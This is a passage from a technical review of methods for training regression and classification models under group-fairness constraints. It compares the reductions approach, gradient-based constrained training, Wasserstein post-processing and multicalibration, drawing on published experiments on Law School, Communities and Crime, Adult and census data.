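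The substitute alone could be misleading. Suppose the cut-off is 0.6 and the substitute for passing is 1 + (f − 0.6)/0.1, or zero when that is negative. A prediction of 0.61 then counts as 1.1 passes and a prediction of 0.9 counts as 4, although each is really one pass. If the multipliers are updated using the real pass rates, they keep rising until the real gap closes, even though the network trains on the substitute.

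The theoretical guarantee for proxy constraints still applies to a randomised classifier, and it holds only if the network player learns well enough, which nobody can ensure for a nonconvex network. A user who keeps only the final network avoids the random draw but loses the guarantee.

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, review more recent methods for constraints estimated from small random batches of data. They tested three of them, along with a simplified version of the first:

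- The smoothed augmented Lagrangian method adds a multiplier term and a squared penalty for violations to the loss. It also pulls the parameters towards a slowly moving average of their past values, which dampens oscillations.
- The switching subgradient method has no multipliers. If a batch meets the constraint within a tolerance, the next step reduces the loss. Otherwise, the next step reduces the violation.
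- The stochastic ghost method finds each step by solving a small optimisation problem on several batches, some of them of random size.

Each method has a convergence proof, but none of the proofs covers the general case of a neural network with nonconvex, nonsmooth losses and constraints. For example, the proof for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian method assumes linear constraints. Kliachkin and colleagues conclude that no algorithm currently has guarantees for the general case. The reduction doesn't avoid the problem, because its guarantee depends on an oracle that ordinary network training may not provide.

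### The 2019 regression experiments

Agarwal and colleagues compared the parity reduction with one direct method, the zero-correlation model of Johnson, Foster and Stine. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | People or communities | Prediction | Protected attribute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | probability of earning over $50,000 a year | gender | logistic |
| Law School | 20,649 | student's grade average | white or non-white | squared |
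| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | violent crimes per 100,000 people | whether the majority is white | squared |

They also drew random samples of 2,000 from Adult and Law School, which made five datasets. They split each evenly between training and testing, and used 40 thresholds and a range of tolerances.

All five tests evaluated numerical predictions. Adult has yes/no labels, but the model predicts a probability, and the disparity measure takes every cut-off into account.

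The cost-sensitive version used linear models and ran only on the three small datasets. The least-squares and logistic versions used linear models on every dataset. On the two large datasets they also used ensembles of decision trees, which heavily overfitted the small datasets.

The reduction lowered disparity substantially with little increase in loss on most of the datasets, but the trade-off was steeper on Communities and Crime. The reduction also did better than the zero-correlation model on the three least-squares tasks. This is unsurprising, since the zero-correlation model offers only one compromise and doesn't control the gaps at individual cut-offs. That compromise was not on the frontier for the Law School training data.

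The other baseline, used for the two logistic tasks, was the 2018 fair-classification reduction, which enforces parity only at a logistic score of zero, where the predicted probability is one half. Agarwal and colleagues gave it the same logistic oracles and evaluated the scores behind its yes/no answers at every cut-off.

The older method did slightly better on both versions of Adult, and the difference was statistically significant on the full dataset. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to their least-squares and logistic heuristics. Another possible reason is that changing a logistic model's coefficients to equalise pass rates at one cut-off also moves the rest of the scores, so parity at one cut-off may bring most of the benefit of parity at all of them.

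The method that beat the regression method was also a reduction, so this result provides little evidence about direct optimisation. It does show that the regression method's extra constraints don't guarantee better performance when the oracle is only approximate. On Adult, the logistic oracle also did better than the least-squares oracle, so it makes sense to use an oracle whose loss matches the loss of interest.

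The running times below are for a single oracle call on 1,000 law students, on a machine with a 2.7 GHz Intel processor and 16 GB of memory:

| Oracle | Model | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-sensitive classification | linear | 18.94 |
| Least squares | linear | 3.48 |
| Least squares | tree ensemble | 3.60 |
| Logistic | linear | 3.62 |
| Logistic | tree ensemble | 3.69 |

The cost-sensitive oracle took more than five times as long as least squares, and its trade-offs were mostly no better. Replacing a linear model with a tree ensemble added only about a tenth of a second, so most of the 3.5 seconds probably went into preparing the data and other overhead, which better code could reduce.

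A run of 50 rounds with two calls per round would take about 6 minutes with least squares and 32 minutes with the cost-sensitive oracle. The zero-correlation model needs only one least-squares fit.

### The 2024 comparison on regression

In a harder test, Ye and colleagues compared the reduction with their alternating method, with models that minimise their two lower bounds, and with the group penalty of Berk et al. They again used the Law School and Communities and Crime tasks, but this time the groups in the crime data were communities with high and low shares of black residents. They averaged the results over ten random splits, each with 70 per cent of the data for training and 30 per cent for testing.

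| Method | Setting varied | Communities and Crime | Law School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein and the two bounds | allowed increase in squared error | 5% to 100% | 1% to 20% |
| Reduction | tolerance | 0.015 to 0.3 | 0.035 to 0.7 |
| Berk et al. | penalty weight | 0.5 to 10 | 0.2 to 4 |

The Wasserstein method had the best trade-off between squared error and W2 distance on both datasets, in training and testing. It brought the distance close to zero with a relatively small increase in error. The model based on group averages gave results similar to those of Berk et al., as expected, because both mainly compare averages. The model based on averages and standard deviations was competitive with the reduction.

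The Wasserstein method minimises W2, so this part of the comparison favours it. Ye and colleagues also measured the largest gap in pass rates, which the reduction constrains. The two methods based on averages did well at low squared error, but allowing more error didn't make them fairer. The Wasserstein method kept improving and also reached small gaps.

The curves give limited evidence about near-perfect parity because of the ranges of settings tested. The reduction was never run with a tolerance below 0.015 on the crime data or 0.035 on Law School, whereas the Wasserstein method was allowed to double the training error on the crime data to reduce the distance. Even so, the Wasserstein method's results weaken the case for using the reduction with linear least squares, because a direct method can match whole distributions on datasets of this size and returns one model instead of a random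 mixture.

### Neural networks on US census data

The 2025 tests by Kliachkin and colleagues used a yes/no classification task: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, from census records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma. The protected attribute was race, divided into white and non-white. The network had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units, and race was not one of its inputs.

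The constraint limited the difference between the two groups' average losses, because a loss changes smoothly enough for gradient training. It therefore didn't limit the difference in positive predictions, although the researchers measured that too. These are average results on test data over ten runs:

| Method | Error rate | Gap in positive predictions | Gap among people with the same true answer |
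|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.209 | 0.098 | 0.155 |
| Fairness penalty | 0.211 | 0.091 | 0.141 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.212 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.223 | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Stochastic ghost | 0.239 | 0.086 | 0.123 |
| Augmented Lagrangian without smoothing | 0.244 | 0.058 | 0.114 |

Each gap is the average distance between a group's rate and the mean of the two groups' rates.

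Kliachkin and colleagues consider the two augmented Lagrangian methods the best compromise. The test results support this for the smoothed version, which reduced both gaps while adding 1.4 percentage points of error. The version without smoothing reduced the gap in positive predictions by more, but it did badly on a third measure, of whether predictions are equally reliable in each group. Its score was 0.221, compared with 0.061 under ordinary training.

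The switching method met the loss constraint best on the training data, but its gap in positive prediction rates was no smaller than under ordinary training. A user who wants parity in these rates should therefore constrain them directly rather than rely on a constraint on losses.

A second test used data from Virginia, with marital status as the protected attribute, divided into five groups. Ordinary training broke the loss constraint for widowed, divorced and never-married people. Adding a penalty fixed this on the training data, but the model eventually broke the constraint for divorced people on the test data. The three constrained methods stayed within the limits and reduced the loss about as well as the penalty did. The penalty's results also depended heavily on its weight, while the constrained methods, especially the smoothed augmented Lagrangian, were less sensitive to their settings.

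A companion paper, *humancompatible.train* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to statistical parity. It limits the difference between each group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate to 0.05, which is the parity constraint from the 2019 paper at a single cut-off. The data covered 46,144 people in Virginia, in the same five marital groups. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian method and the switching method both kept the gaps within bounds in one-minute runs, and the first reduced the loss faster.

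None of these census tests includes the reduction, so they don't show which approach is more accurate. They also don't test a numerical score at many cut-offs. Parity at 40 cut-offs for five groups would need 400 inequalities, and small batches would give noisy estimates of many of them. The batches in these tests contained equal numbers from every group, which helps with small groups but not with cut-offs that few people pass.

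### Which approach to choose

| Approach | Model class | Constraint | Guarantee | Number of fits | Single deterministic model | Needs gradients of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero correlation | linear | equal averages, for two groups | exact on training data | 1 | yes | no |
| Correlation limit | linear | maximum correlation | exact optimum with one quadratic limit | 1 per limit | yes | no |
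| Convex penalty | linear | weighted differences between groups | exact optimum for each weight, but no set gap | 1 per weight | yes | only inside the solver |
| Constrained kernel regression | kernel | equal averages among people with similar outcomes | exact optimum of the convex version | 1 per tolerance | yes | only inside the solver |
| Wasserstein, alternating method | linear in the regression tests | smallest distance within a loss budget | none in advance, but lower bounds for checking | several convex problems per budget | yes | only inside the solver |
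| Gradient training with multipliers or proxies | any differentiable model | group losses, or smooth versions of pass rates | none for general neural networks | about 1 training run per tolerance | yes, if the user keeps only the final model | yes |
| Reduction | any class with a suitable oracle | any short list of linear constraints | close to the best if the oracle is exact | often dozens per tolerance | generally no for parity; yes for group losses after averaging, if the loss is convex | no |

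For a linear model where only the group averages matter, the zero-correlation formula is the simplest choice because it solves one linear equation without running a game for dozens of rounds. The user should still check the gaps at several cut-offs and look for coefficients with implausible signs.

Bounded group loss can also be solved directly when the model is linear and the loss is squared error. The overall loss and every group's loss are then convex in the coefficients, so a general convex solver can find the best model in one run or detect that no model meets the limits. The reduction is more useful when only an ordinary weighted learner is available, or when a convex solver can't train the model, as with tree ensembles.

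For parity across the whole distribution, the Wasserstein method suits a linear model trained on a few thousand people, especially if the distance between predictions matters more than pass rates. The reduction is better when the requirement is a stated limit on the gap at every cut-off. It also makes it easier to keep an existing tree-based system, because decision trees don't provide the smooth gradients that the network methods need. Users of the reduction have to accept a random mixture of models, or choose a single model and measure the gaps again.

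Large neural networks strengthen the case for gradient training. If one fit takes eight hours, 50 rounds with two fits each would take 800 hours, or about a month. Training once with multipliers would take little longer than eight hours. The time saved is smaller if the user needs many trial runs to find good settings, for which Kliachkin and colleagues used a grid search, but the user could do some of that tuning on a smaller network.

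A user could also start each round of the reduction from the previous round's network, so later fits need fewer steps. Or they could train the network once, freeze everything except its last layer, and apply the reduction to that layer. The last layer is a linear model, so repeated fits take little compute, though the frozen features limit how good the trade-off can be. If even one extra training run would take too much compute, adjusting the finished network's predictions may be the only practical choice.

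## Can one fit and a later adjustment replace the repeated fits?

The strongest alternative to the reduction is post-processing, which trains one model without any fairness constraint and then adjusts its outputs. For exact parity under squared error, post-processing gives the best possible predictor if the original model is accurate and the user knows each person's group at prediction time. It needs only one fit, whereas the reduction often needs dozens for each tolerance.

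### Averaging the groups at each rank

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) derives the best adjustment. Let f*(x, a) be the average outcome of people in group a with features x. This is the best unconstrained prediction, and using any other predictor g adds E[(f* − g)²] to the expected squared error. The best fair predictor is therefore the g that minimizes E[(f* − g)²] among those that satisfy parity.

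Exact parity requires the new predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Suppose we know this common distribution. Keeping everyone in a group in the same order moves the group's predictions onto it with the smallest total squared change. For example, moving predictions of 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.5 gives a total squared change of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 if the order stays the same, but 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 if the two people swap places.

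So everyone at a given rank u within their own group, such as the 70th percentile, gets the same new prediction q. Write Q_b(u) for the original prediction at rank u in group b, and p_b for that group's share of the population. The best q minimises Σ_b p_b (Q_b(u) − q)², and the minimum is the weighted average of the original predictions at that rank:

g(x, a) = Σ_b p_b Q_b(u), where u is the person's rank within group a

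The distribution of these averages is the Wasserstein barycentre of the groups' distributions, a kind of weighted midpoint between them.

Suppose group 1 makes up 40 per cent of the population and group 2 makes up 60 per cent. The 70th percentile of predictions is 0.50 in group 1 and 0.60 in group 2. A person at that percentile in either group gets a fair prediction of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.56. The added squared error at this percentile is 0.4 × 0.06² + 0.6 × 0.04² = 0.0024.

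If the predictions are salaries, this matched pair now costs 1.12 instead of 1.10, but the average salary across the population stays the same because the group whose salaries fall is larger.

A user can also move each prediction only part of the way, as with the relative tolerance κ. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022) prove in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* that moving predictions halfway, to 0.53 and 0.58 in the example, halves the average gap in pass rates over all cut-offs.

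### What the adjustment guarantees

The procedure of Chzhen and colleagues works with any fitted regression model. It needs data on additional people from each group, but not their outcomes. It computes predictions for these people, sorts them, and uses half of each group to estimate ranks and the other half to estimate the prediction at each rank. After that, adjusting a new prediction requires only a lookup in a sorted list.

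The fairness guarantee holds for any base model and any distribution of the data. If the smaller of two groups has N of these extra people, the expected largest gap between the groups' pass rates is at most 6/√(N + 1). This bound is 0.19 for N = 1,000 and falls to 0.05 at about N = 14,400. It is cautious, since with 1,000 people in each group, the error in estimating the ranks should typically produce a gap of only about 0.05.

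Satisfying parity does not make the adjusted predictor accurate, since adjusting a model that predicts random numbers would satisfy parity just as well. Chzhen and colleagues also prove that the adjusted predictor approaches the best fair one, but only if the base model approaches f* and the predictions in each group are spread out smoothly enough.

The fairness guarantee also relies on adding tiny random noise, such as 0.00001, to each prediction to break ties. The noise hardly matters if most predictions are different. But in the earlier example where everyone in group b has the same features, they all tie at 0.5, and the noise determines whether each person gets 0.26 or 0.74. These are the same predictions as in the reduction's best mixture, and are just as arbitrary. So with base models that give many people the same prediction, such as small decision trees, predictions again depend on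 a random draw.

The most serious practical limitation is that finding a person's rank within a group requires knowing their group. That attribute may be missing at prediction time, or the law may forbid its use, as in some credit decisions. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) note in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* that US consumer lenders may still use demographic information to design and audit their decision process.

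### Adjusting without the protected attribute

*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) replaces the known group with an estimate. Its method fits one ordinary model for the outcome, η(x), and one classifier for the probability τₐ(x) that a person with features x belongs to group a. Neither model needs the person's group as an input.

Like the reduction, the method restricts predictions to a grid and gives each constraint a multiplier. For a person with features x, the adjusted loss of predicting the grid value v is

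(η(x) − v)² + Σₐ μ_{a,v} (τₐ(x)/pₐ − 1)

where μ_{a,v} is positive if too many people in group a get the value v, and negative if too few do. If τₐ(x) were 1 for the person's own group and 0 for the others, the second term would have the same form as the reduction's adjustment.

Suppose two groups are equally large and the only non-zero multiplier is 0.02, for group 1 at the value 0.6. Predicting 0.6 then adds 0.016 to the loss for someone with a 90 per cent chance of being in group 1 and subtracts 0.016 for someone with a 10 per cent chance. The loss doesn't change for someone with a 50 per cent chance.

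The algorithm finds the multipliers by going through people without outcome labels one at a time and slightly changing the multipliers after each. Each step evaluates a formula instead of refitting a model, so the method is much faster than the reduction. The final predictor is still random: it draws a grid value for each person, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the adjusted loss rises, so values close to the best one are the most likely.

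The tolerance here limits the gap in the share of people who get each grid value, while the reduction's tolerance limits the gap in the share at or above each cut-off. Small gaps at neighbouring values can add up, so with 41 grid values and a tolerance of 0.004, the gap at a cut-off could reach 0.08.

If both η and τ are exact, the excess loss and the constraint violation shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of people the algorithm goes through. With estimates, the bound on the violation grows by the typical error in τₐ(x)/pₐ, so it is looser for small groups. If the estimated probabilities are typically off by 0.05 and a group makes up 10 per cent of the population, the bound grows by about 0.5 and guarantees almost nothing. The fairness guarantee therefore no longer holds for every base model, as it did when the group was known.

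Estimating the group also raises a problem of principle. Divol and Gaucher prove that, with two groups and under mild conditions, the most accurate fair predictor that doesn't see the attribute depends only on a person's expected outcome and a measure of how likely they are to belong to each group. Two people in the same group with the same expected grade can therefore get different predictions if one has features more typical of the other group. The adjustment can even reverse the order of two people within a group, which the rank-based method never does.

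Divol and Gaucher call this indirect disparate treatment, meaning that the predictor treats people differently according to their likely group. A feature unrelated to grades can affect the prediction just because it reveals the group. The result concerns the best attainable predictor, so it also applies to the reduction when the model class is flexible enough to come close to that predictor.

### Losses other than squared error

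The weighted average is the right value at each rank for squared error, but not for every loss. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) extends the rank-based method to absolute error, quantile, Poisson and other losses. It still uses the attribute at prediction time. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* proceeds in three steps:

1. Fit an ordinary model separately in each group.
2. Replace each person's prediction with its rank within the group.
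3. Pool the groups and fit one non-decreasing curve from rank to outcome, using the loss of interest.

Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group, so any curve fitted in the last step satisfies parity. The constrained problem becomes an ordinary fit with a single input, although the fit requires data on people with known outcomes.

In the example with groups of 40 and 60 per cent, suppose the outcomes at the 70th percentile are spread evenly within 0.03 of each group's original prediction. For absolute error, the best common prediction is the median of the pooled outcomes, which is 0.58. The median is closer to the larger group's original prediction than the average of 0.56 is.

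The experiments compared this method with one that adjusts quantile predictions by looking for the fair predictor closest to the original in squared distance. On the Communities and Crime data, this method, which minimises the quantile loss directly, had a lower loss and kept disparity low. They did not compare it with the reduction.

### Head-to-head tests on regression

Chzhen and colleagues compared their adjustment with the reduction on five datasets, using random forests of 1,000 trees as the base model. The 2019 experiments also used two of these datasets, Law School and Communities and Crime. The other three tasks were to predict grades in a US survey of young people (NLSY), final grades of 649 Portuguese secondary students, and first-semester grades of 5,000 university students. The protected attribute was race in the first three datasets and gender in the two student datasets.

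They averaged the results over 30 random splits, with 30 per cent of the data held out for testing. Each cell gives the mean squared error, followed by the largest gap between two groups' pass rates:

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Reduction | Rank-based adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.020; 0.45 | 0.029; 0.13 | 0.033; 0.08 |
| Law School | 0.046; 0.11 | 0.050; 0.04 | 0.064; 0.02 |
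| NLSY | 0.055; 0.55 | 0.065; 0.07 | 0.070; 0.03 |
| Secondary students | 3.59; 0.45 | 3.87; 0.07 | 4.18; 0.02 |
| University students | 1.31; 0.10 | 1.40; 0.02 | 1.49; 0.01 |

The adjustment had the smaller gap on every dataset, and the reduction had the smaller error. On average, the adjustment's error was about 12 per cent higher than the reduction's, and its gap was about 53 per cent smaller. These results don't show which method is better, because the two stopped at different points on the trade-off between error and gap.

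We can roughly compare the reduction with the adjusted forest at the same disparity by choosing at random, for each person, between the ordinary forest's prediction and the adjusted one. On Law School, using the ordinary forest 22 per cent of the time keeps the disparity within the reduction's 0.04 and gives an error of about 0.060, compared with 0.050 for the reduction. The reduction also has a lower error on the other four datasets. But moving each prediction part of the way towards its adjusted value should give a lower error than random mixing, so these results don't settle which method is more accurate.

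The smallest gaps in the table are also hard to trust. The secondary-student test sets had about 195 people. If the two sexes are about equally common, an exactly fair score with many different values would show a gap of roughly 0.12 from sampling noise alone, far more than the reported 0.02. One possible explanation is that the adjustment estimated the ranks from the test students' own features.

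The 2024 experiments tested the method that doesn't need the attribute at prediction time. They used linear models on Communities and Crime and on samples of 2,000 people from Law School and Adult, where the task was to predict age and the protected attribute was sex. In each of ten repetitions, 40 per cent of the data had outcome labels and was used for training, 40 per cent was unlabelled, and 20 per cent was used for testing. The reduction ran once with the same labelled data and once with labels for the unlabelled part as well.

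*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* reports that the adjustment matched or beat the reduction on loss and disparity in both versions of the test. The difference in training time was much clearer:

| Dataset | Adjustment, seconds per tolerance | Reduction, same labelled data | Reduction, twice the labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 5.9 | 199 | 378 |
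| Law School | 0.8 | 136 | 241 |
| Adult | 3.7 | 97 | 175 |

With the same labelled data, the adjustment was 26 to 175 times as fast as the reduction. Part of this difference probably comes from overhead in the reduction's code, which its inventors supplied. Even with better code, the reduction would have to refit its models for every tolerance, while the adjustment can reuse its two fitted models.

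### Evidence from yes/no classification

The largest comparison of this kind concerns classification, not regression. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly US census data with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows. They used equalised odds as the fairness criterion and included both the exponentiated-gradient and grid-search reductions among the methods.

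They wanted to separate the quality of a method's scores from the way it enforces fairness. For each trained model, they first chose a separate cut-off for each group to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call unprocessing, removes the effect of the constraint as far as possible. They then took the model that was most accurate after unprocessing and chose new group cut-offs to meet each level of equalised odds.

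Adjusting this single model matched or beat all the other models at every level of disparity, within the 95 per cent confidence intervals. With gradient-boosted trees, the exponentiated-gradient reduction took about ten times as long to fit as the ordinary model.

However, the most accurate model was an ordinary gradient-boosted model on only two of the five census tasks. On two others, it was a gradient-boosted model trained on data with the correlation between features and race removed, and on the fifth it was one produced by the grid-search reduction. So fairness-aware training sometimes produced better scores, even though the later adjustment was the better way to enforce the constraint.

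Cruz and Hardt explain the result with an earlier theorem that adjusting a nearly optimal score gives a nearly optimal fair classifier. Boosted trees trained on large tables probably produce such scores. The study doesn't cover images or text. The adjustment also requires knowing each person's group to choose the cut-off.

### Where repeated fitting keeps an advantage

The theory behind adjustment assumes an accurate base model from an unrestricted class. If the class is restricted, the best model fit without the fairness constraint may discard information needed for a fair model.

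Suppose two groups are the same size. Half of group 1 has a grade of 0.2 and half has 0.4, while half of group 2 has 0.6 and half has 0.8. For transparency, the university wants a model with only one feature. The model can use either the applicant's region, which coincides with the group, or a pass/fail test, which identifies the half of each group with higher grades.

| Model | Predictions | Squared error | Satisfies parity |
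|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.01 | no |
| Region, then adjustment | 0.5 for everyone | 0.05 | yes |
| Test | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.04 | yes |
| Both features, then adjustment | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.04 | yes |

If the university allows only one feature, unconstrained training chooses the region because it gives the lowest error. No later adjustment can then recover the test result. The reduction with an exact oracle would choose the test, because it takes parity into account while choosing the model. If the university allows both features, the adjustment does as well as the reduction.

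People often restrict the model class because someone has to understand the model. Rank-based adjustment turns a linear model into a separate lookup table for each group, which is harder to explain than a list of coefficients. The reduction uses only linear models, although for parity it generally returns a random mixture of them.

Limits on group losses are another reason to use the reduction. Rank-based adjustment doesn't help meet them, and if the base model is accurate, it can only raise each group's loss or leave it unchanged. When one restricted model has to serve all the groups, repeated weighted fits can lower the loss of a group that exceeds its limit.

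The reduction also has an advantage when the attribute is available for training but not for prediction, and the estimate of group membership is poor. It doesn't need that estimate because it measures gaps using the recorded groups. A user can check whether a poor estimate matters by running the 2024 adjustment and measuring the gaps on held-out people whose groups are known. If the training data doesn't include the attribute either, neither method can run as designed.

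### One fit for constraints chosen later

Multicalibration is a way to keep the single fit without requiring a perfect base model. A predictor of a yes/no outcome is calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the people with a prediction of 0.3 have the outcome. It is multicalibrated if this also holds approximately within each of many overlapping sets of people.

Globus-Harris and colleagues choose these sets using the protected groups and the classifiers in a class H. They prove that the resulting predictor, after a simple adjustment, is about as accurate as the best fair classifier in H. This addresses the weakness in the region example, because the predictor must retain any information the classifiers in H could use.

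The adjustment needs only unlabelled data and one parameter per group, even if the groups overlap. Ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, but the adjustment still needs only ten parameters. The reduction, by contrast, has to redo its fits whenever the constraint changes.

The initial fit is more demanding than ordinary training. Globus-Harris and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as solving one fair learning problem, so the saving comes from reusing the fit for several constraints or tolerances. Reductions can also help here, since *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) obtains multicalibration itself through black-box calls to an online learner.

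In *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*, Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022) go further by leaving both the loss and the constraints open until after training. Only the groups have to be known in advance, and they can't overlap. The user then solves the constrained problem as if the predicted probabilities were the true ones. The final decisions can be numbers, such as amounts of money, but the paper's version of statistical parity requires only that each group have the same average decision. One theorem allows non-convex constraints, which could in principle include limits on pass rates at fixed cut-offs. Like Globus-Harris and colleagues, Hu and colleagues prove their results for yes/no outcomes, so neither guarantee directly covers a numerical label such as a grade average.
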